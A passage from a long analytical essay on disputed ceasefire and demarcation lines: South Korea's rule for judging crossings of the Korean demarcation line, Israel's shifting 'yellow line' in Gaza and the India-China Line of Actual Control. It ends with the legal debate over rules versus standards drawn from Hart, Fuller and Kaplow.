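South Korea takes its line from military maps that it made with an American mapping agency in 2004 and has used since 2011. The United Nations Command worked out its own line in 2014 and 2015 and has applied it since 2016. *JCS*, The Asia Business Daily's report on South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, cites a defence ministry official who said that about 60 percent of the two lines does not match. In some areas they are several dozen metres apart.

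Both mapmakers started from the armistice maps, the surviving markers and the terrain. Where no marker survives, two careful readings of the same pencil line can differ by up to 50 metres, so a gap of that size does not show that either mapmaker made a mistake.

North Korea uses old Soviet maps, according to The Asia Business Daily, and calls the line its "border". The Korea Times' *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role* reports that the North has not said publicly where that border runs. For decades the three versions of the line coexisted without much trouble. That changed after North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, declared the two Koreas hostile states in December 2023. In April 2024 his troops began to clear land, lay mines and build fences and roads close to where they understood the line to be.

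A road near Yeoncheon shows how hard the resulting cases can be to judge. In the summer of 2026 a South Korean company, TelePIX, found on satellite images that about 160 metres of a North Korean military road lay south of the demarcation line, by 57 metres at the deepest point. The company warned that its measurement had a margin of error and needed checking. If the analysts measured from the middle of the pencil stroke, its width can't account for the full 57 metres, because the stroke covers only 25 metres on either side. But reference lines can differ by several dozen metres and the images have their own margin of error, so the road could still lie north of one of those lines. The South Korean military did not directly address the apparent crossing.

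### South Korea's decision rule

A soldier on guard can't wait for cartographers to agree. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore gave front-line units a rule for deciding whether North Korean troops have crossed. They issued it as guidance in June 2024, put it in the border operations manual in September 2025 and explained it publicly that December. As an algorithm it runs like this:

1. If the unit can identify a marker on the ground, it decides by the marker.
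2. If not, it looks up two lines at that place: the one on the South Korean military map, and the one that joins the United Nations Command's marker coordinates.
3. It takes whichever of the two is farther south.
4. If the North Korean soldier is south of that line, he has crossed. Otherwise he has not.

Suppose a North Korean soldier is cutting brush where no marker survives. The line on the military map runs 30 metres north of the Command's line, and he is between them, 20 metres north of the Command's line. The unit uses the Command's line, which is farther south, so he has not crossed. If the two lines were swapped and the unit used the map's line, he still would not have crossed. In either case, if he walks 25 metres south, he is past both lines and the unit may fire warning shots.

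Let *y* be the soldier's position measured northwards, *a* the position of the map's line and *b* that of the Command's. Then the rule is

**crossing if *y* < min(*a*, *b*)**

which is the same as requiring *y* < *a* and *y* < *b*. A crossing counts only if both maps show one. In the terms used for the 2 km rule earlier, the strip between the lines is undetermined, and Seoul has chosen "no crossing" as the default there.

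The rule's main benefit is that South Korean troops don't fire at someone who is still on his own side according to the Command's map. A ministry official explained the rule by saying that acting on Seoul's line alone could put the military in conflict with the Command and in breach of the armistice. The rule also gives a young officer an answer within minutes. And when both maps confirm a crossing, it is harder for people in Seoul or at the Command to dismiss it as a mapping error.

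Critics say the rule favours North Korean troops, because it lets them come farther south, into the strip between the two lines, before anyone counts it as a crossing. If the lines lay 30 metres apart along 60 percent of their length, the strip would cover about 4.5 square kilometres, less than half a percent of the zone. The strip is small, but the North builds permanent works, and a fence built there will still be standing when the two sides next discuss where the line runs. South Korea keeps its claim to the strip, but holding fire there has made the claim harder to enforce.

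The rule leaves out Pyongyang's line, and Seoul could hardly add it. If the rule used the most southerly of three lines, North Korea could move the threshold south by publishing a line deep in the South. But without Pyongyang's line, the rule cannot prevent every clash over maps. If the North's map puts the line south of the other two, North Korean soldiers will draw warning shots while they believe they are still on their own side.

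Some North Korean soldiers who cross the line do seem to believe they haven't. Kim Sung Yoon, a South Korean brigadier general, told The New York Times, as Antena 3 retells it, that soldiers consulted their own map after warning shots and didn't appear to think they had crossed. An official of the Joint Chiefs told The Korea Times that soldiers have come back with maps and binoculars to check their position, and have sometimes moved their work site. Others stuffed cotton in their ears and kept working, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. They may have been acting in defiance, or they may have thought they were on their own land.

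The rule leaves some cases open. A surviving marker fixes a point on the line but not the line's direction. The Joint Chiefs' statement doesn't specify how close a marker must be to count, which matters when the average gap between markers is a kilometre. It also doesn't specify how much error is allowed in locating the soldier. The Joint Chiefs describe the step used without markers as a "comprehensive judgment", which presumably leaves officers some discretion.

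Within a week, the United Nations Command responded that the demarcation line is under its authority and that military talks about the line should take place "under the auspices of the command". Its objection was about who may decide where the line runs, and its statement did not identify any place where Seoul's rule puts the line in the wrong place. The objection is awkward for Seoul because its rule uses the Command's line wherever that line is farther south. The Command still has a point, because if one party may adopt its own working line for good reasons, it is hard to tell the other party that it may not.

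### Counting the crossings

If the military uses this rule to count crossings as well as to respond to them, Seoul's figures depend on it, and a count by either map alone would probably be higher. The published figures don't quite agree. For 2025, The Asia Business Daily's fuller report gives 17 crossings, 11 of them in November, while its shorter version gives 16, with 10 in November. The fuller report's headline gives 17 warning shots since the start of 2024, but its text gives 21 incidents of warning fire.

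The number of crossings rose steeply in 2026. The defence columnist Yang reported five by late June in *UNC and Defense Ministry in Continued Dispute*. South Korea's military intelligence counted about 20 in August and about 30 in September. ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026) gives 50 for the year up to October, and The Straits Times' *DMZ blast exposes heightened dangers along North Korea-South Korea border* gives more than 50, which fits the monthly figures slightly better. In October, Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said, "Our soldiers have never crossed the border even once."

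### Which works the zone permits

Seoul and the United Nations Command also disagree about what North Korea may build on its own side of the demarcation line, which no survey could settle. By June 2026, North Korean troops had reportedly put up fences 80 to 90 metres north of the line and cleared land for laying mines within five to ten metres of it. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's border reinforcement move not violation of armistice* (2026) reports that South Korea's military called this a "clear violation" on 22 June.

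Seoul bases its argument on the purpose of the zone. Chung Binna, a ministry spokesperson, pointed out in The Korea Times (2026) that the armistice created the buffer to prevent incidents that could restart the war. In the ministry's view, fences and minefields right next to the line leave no working buffer.

The Command replied with a fact sheet, published on 23 June according to DW's *South Korea airs concerns over North Korean border activity* (2026) and on 24 June according to Yang. The fact sheet treats the armistice as a set of specific prohibitions. North Korea may build fences and roads and lay defensive mines north of the line, but it may not bring in heavy weapons or drones. The Command had found no sign that it had done so. Mines south of the line are "an automatic violation", and the Command was still investigating reports that some fences and mines had crossed the line.

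It also pointed out that South Korea had more than 36 road, fence and clearing projects under way in its half of the zone, and said that the same standard applied to both sides. South Korea's fences are reportedly much farther from the line, although both sides had moved theirs into the zone by the 1970s. South Korea has also mined the zone in the past, but a Joint Chiefs official told The Korea Times that it has laid no new mines in response to the North's campaign.

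The Command classes fences, roads and clearing as "civil administration", according to The Korea Herald. This seems a strained description of barbed wire that soldiers put up facing an enemy army. The label is also convenient for the Command, because its *UNC Statement on UNCMAC authorities and procedures* quotes the armistice as making its commander responsible for civil administration in the southern half, and the Command was already resisting a South Korean bill to let the government approve civilian visits there. But the practical argument for the Command's reading doesn't depend on the label. Michael Bosack, a senior official of the Command's armistice commission until November 2025, saw no evidence that the works were hostile and expects them to reduce unauthorised crossings in the long run.

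A professor at a South Korean defence research institute, who spoke to The Korea Herald anonymously, thought the Command's reading legally defensible and Seoul's concern understandable. The two readings require very different precision about where the demarcation line is. Seoul considers a fence 85 metres away too close, and it would still be too close if the line turned out to be 30 metres farther north or south. Under the Command's reading, the same mine is lawful defence a metre north of the line and an automatic violation a metre south of it. The Command's test is easier to apply on paper, but it depends on a line that nobody can locate to within a metre. Seoul's test does not need that precision, although the ministry has not said at what distance a fence becomes acceptable.

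### The mines of 21 September

On 21 September 2026, 18 South Korean soldiers entered an overgrown part of the western zone where no South Korean soldier had been for decades. They were clearing a path for the United Nations Command to inspect a place where North Korea was suspected of laying mines on the southern side. Two mines exploded. Most reports give three injured, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely* gives two. The lower figure may include only serious injuries, since Proto Thema's *Αποστολή στα σύνορα Βορείου και Νοτίου Κορέας*, a Greek report from the border, gives three injured, two of them seriously.

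South Korea and the Command investigated together and, according to The Straits Times, concluded on 5 October that North Korea had deliberately planted the two mines, perhaps as recently as a year earlier, and that the site was ten metres south of the demarcation line. *Korea, U.S. form joint team to counter China, Russia intervention*, a later report in Korea JoongAng Daily, however, states that the Command had confirmed a breach of the armistice only for a single mine found near the blast site.

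Ten metres is much less than the width of the pencil line on the 1953 map, so anyone who had only that map would have to call the site undetermined. But South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, said that it was not in a disputed area. He may well be right for Seoul and the Command, because their lines match along about 40 percent of the boundary, and a surviving marker nearby would settle the point for both. But he can't know where the site lies on North Korea's map, which Pyongyang has not published. The finding that soldiers planted the mines deliberately also doesn't establish whether they knew they were south of the line. The Straits Times treats both a provocation and a misjudgment as possible.

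North Korea's foreign ministry called the incident a "farce" on 6 October and accused Seoul of making it up, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea proposes military talks with DPRK over border line issue* (2026). It also threatened to respond immediately if even a spark of fire from the South went a millimetre over the border. Pak Jong-chon, an adviser to North Korea's defence ministry, said later that month that "our army knows where our borderline is better than any others". Pyongyang thus maintains that an exact border exists and that its troops have always kept to it. Unless it publishes the border's location, nobody else can check that claim, and a South Korean patrol can't be sure of avoiding the threatened response.

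### Offers of talks

On 23 October South Korea proposed military talks to jointly confirm the exact location of the line, restore the military telephone links and prevent accidental clashes. It said the United Nations Command could take part. The deputy defence minister, Kim Hong-cheol, acknowledged that troops on both sides act on their own understanding of the line, and linked this to the recent crossings and South Korea's warning shots. This was a considerable concession, because his government had just reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking the armistice. The talks would be the first formal ones between the two militaries since October 2018.

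North Korea had ignored a similar offer of talks in November 2025. Yang reports that the ministry said it had made that offer through the Command, but that the Command denied passing it on.

By mid-November 2026 there was no sign of talks. North Korea had rejected a United Nations call for dialogue and displayed artillery near the border, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korean troops sharpen skills near tense DMZ*. South Korea had detected no new activity in the zone apart from preparations for propaganda loudspeakers. A retired South Korean general who had negotiated with the North said the zone no longer had an agreed demarcation line, as Park (2026) reported in *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*. The 1953 line is still on the armistice map, but the two armies have no agreed way to find it on the ground.

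The Command's commander, General Xavier Brunson, has since denied that it turns a "blind eye" to North Korea's works. He said it investigates every alleged crossing and has sometimes found clear violations on both sides.

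## Who gains when a line or buffer zone is left undefined?

Suppose two armies agree to withdraw two kilometres each from a line running north to south. The western army's map puts the line 100 metres farther east than the eastern army's map does, so each army counts the strip between the two lines as its own. Each then measures two kilometres from the line on its own map. The western army stops 1,900 metres west of the eastern army's line and the eastern army stops 2,000 metres east of it, which leaves 3,900 metres between them instead of 4,000.

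Both armies have kept the agreement by their own maps, yet each finds the other only 1,900 metres from the line and can accuse it of stopping 100 metres short. If the maps differed the other way, so that neither army claimed the strip, the gap would be 4,100 metres and each would find the other farther back than it had to be. With *w* for the withdrawal and *s* for the width of a strip that both sides claim,

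**gap = 2*w* − *s***

where *s* is negative if neither side claims the strip. The formula no longer applies if both armies measure from the same line, because the gap is then 2*w* wherever that line runs.

| Line used | West stops at | East stops at | Gap | What the eastern army sees on its own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each its own, both claim the strip | −1,900 | 2,000 | 3,900 m | Itself 2,000 m back, the other 1,900 m |
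| Each its own, neither claims the strip | −2,100 | 2,000 | 4,100 m | Itself 2,000 m back, the other 2,100 m |
| The western army's, for both | −1,900 | 2,100 | 4,000 m | Itself 2,100 m back, the other 1,900 m |

While each army uses its own map, both lose some trust through the disagreement and neither gains any land. The western army gains land only if its line applies to both sides. The buffer then keeps its full width but lies 100 metres farther east, which gives the western army five square kilometres along 50 kilometres of line.

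A stronger army can exploit an undefined line in three ways. First, it can place the markers, since soldiers and farmers usually go by the posts they see rather than a map. Second, it can choose the baseline from which the two sides measure the buffer. Suppose an army has advanced three kilometres past the line its opponent recognises, and both sides then withdraw 1.5 kilometres from where they met. The advancing army is still 1.5 kilometres over the line and its opponent is 4.5 kilometres behind it, so the whole buffer lies on the opponent's side of that line. Third, the stronger army can enforce its own reading by shooting or by blocking patrols, so that people on the other side bear the risk of any doubt about where the line is.

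### The yellow line in Gaza

In October 2025 Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ran Gaza, accepted a US-brokered ceasefire. Israeli troops were to withdraw to a "yellow line" inside Gaza and stay there until a fuller withdrawal, which the deal tied to Hamas's disarmament. According to *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, neither the deal nor any Israeli or American official ever defined the line precisely.

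BBC's *New images show Israeli control line deeper into Gaza than expected* reports that the White House, President Trump and the Israeli military each posted a different map in the run-up to the ceasefire. ZNetwork's *Israel Is Preparing for a Permanent Presence in Gaza, Satellite Images Reveal* reports that Trump's map left Israel holding 58 percent of Gaza, while a map the military posted after the ceasefire began left it 53 percent, a difference of about 18 square kilometres.

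The military then began to mark the line on the ground with concrete blocks with yellow posts 3.5 metres high, one every 200 metres, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF officially marks yellow line in Gaza*. The stated purpose was to reduce friction and give troops "tactical clarity".

BBC journalists checked the blocks' positions by matching video footage and satellite images to places on the military's own online map. Near al-Atatra in the north, six blocks stood up to 520 metres beyond the mapped line, on the Palestinian side. Ten more near Khan Younis in the south stood 180 to 290 metres beyond it. Since the journalists used the military's map, the result doesn't depend on which of the competing maps was right.

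Some analysts who spoke to the BBC thought the blocks might be an early warning, placed ahead of the real line or beside roads and walls where people would notice them. That would be a sensible precaution if people could safely pass the blocks, but Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, appeared to treat them as the line itself and warned that any attempt to cross would be "met with fire".

Israeli officials have given other explanations. The Independent's *Israeli troops kill Palestinians for crossing a vague ceasefire line* reports that one told the Associated Press the blocks were only a few metres off the map. Aaj News' *How Israel moved its 'Yellow Line' deeper into a shattered Gaza City* (2026) reports that a military source told Reuters that homes and other obstacles made it impossible to follow the map exactly, and called the published maps "illustrations". Obstacles could explain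 a shift of tens of metres, but hardly one of 520. It is also hard to claim both that the blocks follow the map almost exactly and that the map is only an illustration.

By January 2026 the BBC had located 221 blocks. It found that troops had moved 16 of them deeper into Palestinian-held land, and that more than half of the other 205 were beyond the mapped line, according to Arab News' *Israel operating beyond ceasefire line in Gaza, satellite images suggest* (2026). The size of the deviations and the direction of the later moves are better evidence of bias than the share of blocks beyond the line, because careless but unbiased crews would also put about half their blocks on the far side. In the Al-Tuffah district of Gaza City, troops put blocks beyond the line and then, between 2 and 13 December, moved them about 200 metres farther in. Aaj News reports that the military later destroyed at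 least 40 buildings in the area.

Residents noticed the moves before analysts did. In November 2025, a man in the Shujaiya district woke to find a block marking the withdrawal line on his doorstep. He said in Arab News' *Gazans despair as Israeli forces mark withdrawal line* (2025) that the previous block had been about a kilometre away. The Israeli military responded that it was marking the line and "not expanding it in any way".

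### Deaths near the line

The Gaza Health Ministry counted 447 Palestinians killed between the start of the ceasefire and mid-January 2026. It said Israeli gunfire near the line had killed at least 77 of them, 62 of whom had crossed it. The military acknowledged killing 57 people around the line over the same period. These totals are fairly close, and the larger disagreement is about who the dead were. The military said most were militants, while the Associated Press found teenagers and young children among them.

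A military official told the news agency that troops call out a warning and then fire warning shots when someone crosses. He acknowledged that they had killed some civilians. The military says it fires at people who threaten its troops, and some of its soldiers have died near the line, including two in an attack in Rafah in October 2025. But The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that some soldiers described orders to kill anyone who crossed.

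Later United Nations counts are higher. Michigan Public's *9 months into a ceasefire, Israel now controls nearly 70% of Gaza* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, cites the UN humanitarian office's figure of about 200 deaths close to the lines. The UN human rights office had verified 331 by the end of July, including 66 children and 27 women, according to Mesazhi's *OKB dokumenton vrasjen e 1.076 palestinezëve në Gaza*. In many cases the office found no indication that the victims had posed a threat, and troops killed some people inside their tents. The figures are only weeks apart, so the two offices probably defined "near the line" differently, and any definition is hard to apply when the line moves.

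For people between the mapped line and the blocks, it matters a great deal which one soldiers follow. On 19 December, an airstrike hit a school building in Al-Tuffah and killed five people, according to local authorities. On the map, the school was 330 metres outside the Israeli zone, but it was close to a block that troops had moved. Under South Korea's rule for the Korean demarcation line, a soldier between two versions of the line gets the benefit of the doubt, but people in Gaza have had no such protection.

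Under the law of armed conflict, a farmer who strays across the line is still a civilian, so the line's exact position shouldn't decide such cases. Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, a professor of international law, told the BBC that even beyond the yellow line, Israel may target only fighters and people taking a direct part in the hostilities.

### From blocks to a barrier

In mid-March 2026 the Israeli military created an "orange zone" beyond the yellow line, covering another tenth of Gaza. It showed the zone on maps given to aid groups and required them to give notice before entering, but Michigan Public reports that it put up no markers. The army says the zone is meant to make aid deliveries safe, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF launches rare Gaza operation beyond Yellow Line, orders civilians out* (2026). Aid groups responded by suspending work in the northern part of the zone until somebody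 clarified its status.

In July, residents of at least five areas told Reuters that troops had moved the blocks further forward within the previous ten days (al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj, 2026, *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home*). The military again said that it was marking the line clearly to reduce contact between troops and civilians. But other Israeli officials told Ynet that the operation was meant to put pressure on Hamas and create wider security zones for troops and nearby Israeli communities.

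Meanwhile engineers were building a barrier of ditches and earth banks. By July it was more than 22 kilometres long, in a territory about 40 kilometres long. At Jabaliya in the north, the banks follow the blocks rather than the military's mapped line, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Turning the Yellow Line Splitting Gaza into a Physical Barrier*. The blocks there have set the position of a barrier that is much harder to move. L'Orient Today's *Israeli land barrier expands beyond 'cease-fire' line into Hamas-held areas, Haaretz reports* (2026) says the newspaper Haaretz found from satellite images that the barrier ran about 400 metres beyond the line near Khan Younis and up to 1,300 metres beyond it around Rafah. The military said the barrier was meant to stop infiltration and protect its troops and Israeli communities.

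In August the expansion seemed to stop. *The new directive IDF troops in Gaza received* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that troops were ordered not to take more land after Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met American envoys. A day later, *Did Israel quietly withdraw in Gaza at Trump's request?* (Israel National News, 2026) reported a withdrawal to the original yellow line. Any withdrawal was over by 11 October, when the army was again pushing the line forward, according to *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026).

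*Israeli military begins a new thrust in Gaza, witnesses say* (al-Mughrabi, 2026) reported that Israeli tanks rolled onto the main north–south road, west of the line, on 18 November. The military said it was destroying a tunnel that threatened its troops and that its deployment still complied with the ceasefire. Hamas called the operation a violation. On 1 December the military announced that it had finished the southern part of the barrier and was strengthening its defences along the line in the north (The Times of Israel, *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza*).

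Published figures for Israel's share of Gaza have varied a good deal, partly because they measure different things:

| Date | Share | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 58% | Map posted by Trump | ZNetwork |
| October 2025 | 53% | Military's map after the ceasefire began | ZNetwork |
| Late April 2026 | 64% | Estimate of land under effective control | al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj |
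| July 2026 | nearly 70% | Israeli leaders' remarks and maps of restricted access for aid groups | Michigan Public |
| August 2026 | 53% | Reported withdrawal to the original line | Israel National News |
| August 2026 | about 65% | Land under Israeli restrictions, from Haaretz | L'Orient Today |
| October 2026 | about 64% | Land under the army's control | Ben Kimon and Halabi |
| December 2026 | around 70% | No method given | The Times of Israel |

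The highest figures probably include the orange zone. The BBC found 221 blocks, placed 200 metres apart, and nearly ten kilometres with no blocks, which suggests that the line is a little over 50 kilometres long. Going from 53 to 70 percent of Gaza means taking about 62 square kilometres, so the line would have had to move by more than a kilometre on average, but The Times of Israel puts the move at several hundred metres. The orange zone may well deserve to count as controlled, since aid workers need Israel's permission to travel there, but no blocks mark it for the families who live there.

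### Would a shared map have helped in Gaza?

A map with coordinates, accepted by both sides and the mediators, would have settled on the first day whether Israel held 53 or 58 percent. Residents with a working phone could have checked their position. Chris Osiek, an analyst who located many of the blocks from videos, told the Associated Press that the lack of coordinates left the army free to interpret the line as it liked. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, similarly told the BBC that the distance between map and blocks lets Israel change where Gazans may live without announcing a new border.

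The vagueness probably helped Israel in the first months. But the military had published a map good enough for journalists to show that the blocks were in the wrong place, and the blocks still stayed where they were. There was nobody to order them back. US Central Command, which monitors the ceasefire, would not comment on the barrier.

Vagueness played an even smaller part in the later expansion. In December 2025 Eyal Zamir, the Israeli military's chief of staff, called the yellow line "a new border line". In May 2026 Netanyahu said openly that Israel would extend its control to 70 percent of Gaza. Israel argues that Hamas has refused to disarm, which was the condition for further withdrawal, and a better map can't resolve that. The reported withdrawal in August also came after American pressure, without a new survey. A shared map would have made the early moves harder to deny, and would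 have saved some lives near the line if soldiers had kept to it, but it would not by itself have stopped a government that had decided to take more land.

### A line that India and China never mapped together

India and China fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. In the meantime, their armies are supposed to respect a Line of Actual Control, which is roughly 3,500 kilometres long (Defense News, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*, 2026). In a 1993 agreement, both governments promised not to overstep this line and to jointly check it wherever they disagreed about its course. A second agreement in 1996 banned shooting within two kilometres of the line and provided for limits on troops and heavy weapons nearby. In it, the governments also acknowledged that some provisions could not fully work until they had a common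 understanding of the line, and they called for an exchange of maps.

The two governments exchanged maps of the middle sector, the least disputed, in 2000. They tried to do the same for the western sector in 2002 but failed, and the process stalled. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its claim in such an exchange, because a modest line would become the most it could ask for later.

Without a common line, even the ban on shooting has a gap. The ban covers two kilometres on either side of each version of the line, so if the two versions lie five kilometres apart, it does not apply to a one-kilometre strip midway between them, which both armies claim and patrol.

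In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley in eastern Ladakh. Twenty Indians died, and China acknowledged four deaths of its own. Commanders then agreed on a buffer zone three kilometres wide, with 1.5 kilometres on either side. According to The Hindu, further agreements up to September 2022 created buffers several kilometres wide elsewhere in eastern Ladakh: on the north bank of the lake Pangong Tso, in the Kailash Range to its south, and at Gogra and Hot Springs.

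Indian military analysts complained that these zones pushed Indian soldiers back into Indian territory. If Chinese troops had advanced past the line as India understood it, equal withdrawals from the place where the two armies met would leave much or all of the buffer on India's side of that line. China would describe it differently, since by its own understanding of the line its troops had not crossed it. How much land each side gave up therefore depends on which line is used as the baseline.

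Critics most often cite a figure from an Indian police paper of January 2023, which said that Indian forces had lost access to 26 of 65 patrolling points. The paper attributed the loss to both Chinese incursions and the disengagement that followed, so the figure doesn't show how much access India lost to the buffers alone. The buffers also bar Chinese patrols, and India had pushed forward too, taking heights in the Kailash Range in August 2020 that it gave up in the disengagement there. Losing access still matters even if the legal claim survives, because under an arrangement based on actual control, patrols are a large part of the evidence of that control.

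Equal withdrawal distances, such as 1.5 kilometres each, may also favour China. The Tribune's *Trimming of Chinese forces along LAC 'partial' step, 50,000 still deployed* points out that Chinese troops can return to forward positions faster because their side is largely a flat plateau, while India's is steep mountain.

### What October 2024 left open

On 21 October 2024 India announced an agreement with China on patrolling. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that it restored the situation of 2020 and that disengagement was complete. The next day the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said the talks had not reopened the earlier disengagement agreements. The return to 2020 applied only to Depsang and Demchok, the last two places where the armies faced each other. Ashok Kantha, a former ambassador to China, told The Hindu that the government was contradicting itself if the buffer zones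 remained. An official denied any contradiction, and the foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the buffer zones would remain.

Bhat (2026), in *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade*, writes that Indian troops at Depsang regained access to patrolling points 10 to 13, which Chinese forces had blocked. But the arrangement didn't settle where the line itself ran, how long the older buffers would last, or whether anyone could patrol inside them. India's army chief said at the time that each side needed to reassure the other that it wasn't "creeping into buffer zones".

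Indian and Chinese troops faced off around Taksing in Arunachal Pradesh, in the border's eastern sector, in July and August 2026, and the head of India's border police said in October that confrontations there were continuing, according to Hindustan Times' *LAC situation gets 'disturbed' when Chinese troops diverge from patrolling patterns*. India's foreign ministry blamed Chinese forces for departing from "established patrolling patterns". Defence sources cited by DNA India gave a more neutral explanation for the face-offs at two places in the area, Asaphila and Longju, saying the two armies have different perceptions of the line there.

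If the defence sources are right, a shared map could prevent many of these encounters. Even exchanging two conflicting maps would help, because commanders would know where the claims overlap and could agree on separate patrol days and place a buffer evenly across the disputed strip. If the foreign ministry is right, Chinese patrols are departing from a routine they already know, and a map would mainly make that easier to prove. The evidence from 2020 is also mixed, because different views of the line can explain why patrols kept meeting, but not why both countries then sent tens of thousands of troops to the border.

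A shared map is also harder for India and China to agree on than it is in Gaza, because drawing it would mean settling much of their dispute. Indian and Chinese commanders finished nearly ten days of talks on the Arunachal border in November 2026, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026). The two governments have agreed to discuss how to improve their understanding of the line "in appropriate areas". Bhat describes a plan to delimit the easier middle and Sikkim sectors first, which critics in India dislike because it leaves the western and eastern disputes for later. Under this plan, soldiers at Galwan and Taksing would be among the last to get an agreed line.

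## Is a more precise rule always a better rule?

The disputes in Gaza and the Himalayas are a reason to make boundary rules precise, but lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether a rule should always be as precise as possible. Their favourite example is a ban on vehicles in a park.

Legal scholars would call the 90 km/h speed limit from the first section a rule, because it sets in advance what is allowed, and "drive reasonably" a standard. A boundary rule can take either form. "No armed personnel within 2 km of the line" is a rule in this narrower sense, and "no forces close enough to provoke the other side" is a standard.

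### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a law that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people couldn't use it to communicate rules. He called these the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful cases around them the penumbra. A judge can't deduce the answer to a case in the penumbra from the wording, so somebody has to choose, and Hart thought a sensible choice would be based on the law's aims.

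Hart was responding to the American legal realists, who doubted that rules decide much in court. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart thought many of them had spent too long on difficult appeals, which people litigate because the answer is unclear. Boundary disputes reported in newspapers are a skewed sample in the same way, since few journalists visit the parts of a boundary that both armies accept.

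The check function from the first section returns "inside" for a case in the core and "undetermined" for one in the penumbra. A definition of "vehicle" can settle most of the undetermined cases but settle some of them wrongly. Hart described a judge who mechanically defines a vehicle by three features of an ordinary car: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. This definition bans a child's electric toy car but allows bicycles and aeroplanes, results that nobody who wanted a quiet or safe park would choose.

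It is sometimes worth accepting wrong answers from a rule. Schauer believes that Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park came from a 1931 case in which a man had moved a stolen aeroplane across a state line. The US Supreme Court held that the aeroplane wasn't a "vehicle" under the statute. Hart saw a respectable reason for reading criminal laws this way: it may be fairer to punish people only under the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, even if the law then fails to cover some of the conduct it was meant to cover.

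In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller argued that words alone do not settle even the core of a rule. He imagined that some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park, and that neighbours who find it ugly appeal to the ban on vehicles. He asked whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra. In Fuller's view, people find the ordinary car easy because they already know roughly what the ban is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted quiet or wanted to protect pedestrians.

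Fuller's other example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who had fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but was still awake. Read literally, the law requires the judge to fine the passenger and release the man with the pillow. Fuller asked whether a judge who did the opposite would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly thought not.

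Fuller's truck and Hart's roller skates pose different problems. A drafter can deal with roller skates by adding them to a list. But a working truck is a vehicle in ordinary English, so the rule's wording already clearly covers it, and a tighter definition of "vehicle" would only make that unwelcome answer more certain.

The law's wording can still matter in the truck example, because a park keeper could agree that the law bans the truck and ask the council for an exception. Schauer thinks the deeper disagreement is about formality, meaning how closely officials should follow the wording when the result is silly, and he allows that legal systems may differ on this.

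Purposes can also be vague. Whether the council wanted quiet or safety, its rule would exclude a noisy car. But a fast electric bicycle is quiet and dangerous, while an ice-cream van parked with its chimes on is safe and loud. To decide those cases, a judge has to know which purpose the council had in mind, or how much it cared about each. Enemies may not share a purpose at all. When Seoul and the United Nations Command argued over North Korea's fences in the Demilitarized Zone, Seoul relied on the purpose of the buffer and the Command on a list of prohibitions. Parties who distrust each other have more reason to go by the words, because otherwise whoever states the purpose can change the rule.

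Lay people consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when they judge whether someone has broken it. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida asked people to judge cases where the two conflicted. Wording had more influence overall. Purpose counted for more when conditions favoured a spontaneous judgment, and wording when they encouraged analysis. If this carries over to real boundaries, a guard who must decide in seconds and a lawyer who reviews the decision a month later may apply the same sentence differently, even if both are honest. The experiment measured how people judge, so it can't settle which reading should prevail.

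### What precision costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two as a comparison of costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because its drafters have to work out the content beforehand. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to work out what it requires before they act and a judge has to do so again afterwards. Drafting is a one-time cost, but the cost of interpretation recurs with each case, so the choice depends on how often cases come up.

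Let *D* be the cost of drafting, *a* the cost of applying the text to one case, and *n* the number of cases. Then the rule is cheaper if

***n* > (*D*(rule) − *D*(standard)) / (*a*(standard) − *a*(rule))**

Suppose a town can write a list of banned vehicles for 50,000 dollars, after surveys and hearings, and that a keeper then needs 20 dollars' worth of time per case. Or it can ban "vehicles that unreasonably disturb visitors" for 5,000 dollars and spend 320 dollars on each case, mostly on arguments about what is unreasonable. The list costs 45,000 dollars more to write and saves 300 dollars per case, so it pays after 150 cases. (These numbers are invented, like those in the rest of the example.)

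The list will make mistakes. It will keep out some harmless vehicles, which makes it overinclusive, and let in some harmful ones, which makes it underinclusive. Suppose keeping out a harmless vehicle costs 500 dollars and letting in a harmful one costs 5,000. If the list makes the first mistake in 10 percent of cases and the second in 4 percent, mistakes add 50 + 200 = 250 dollars to the average case. A keeper who judges each vehicle separately makes them in only 5 percent and 1.5 percent of cases, which adds 25 + 75 = 100 dollars. With mistakes included, the list saves only 150 dollars per case and needs 300 cases to pay for itself.

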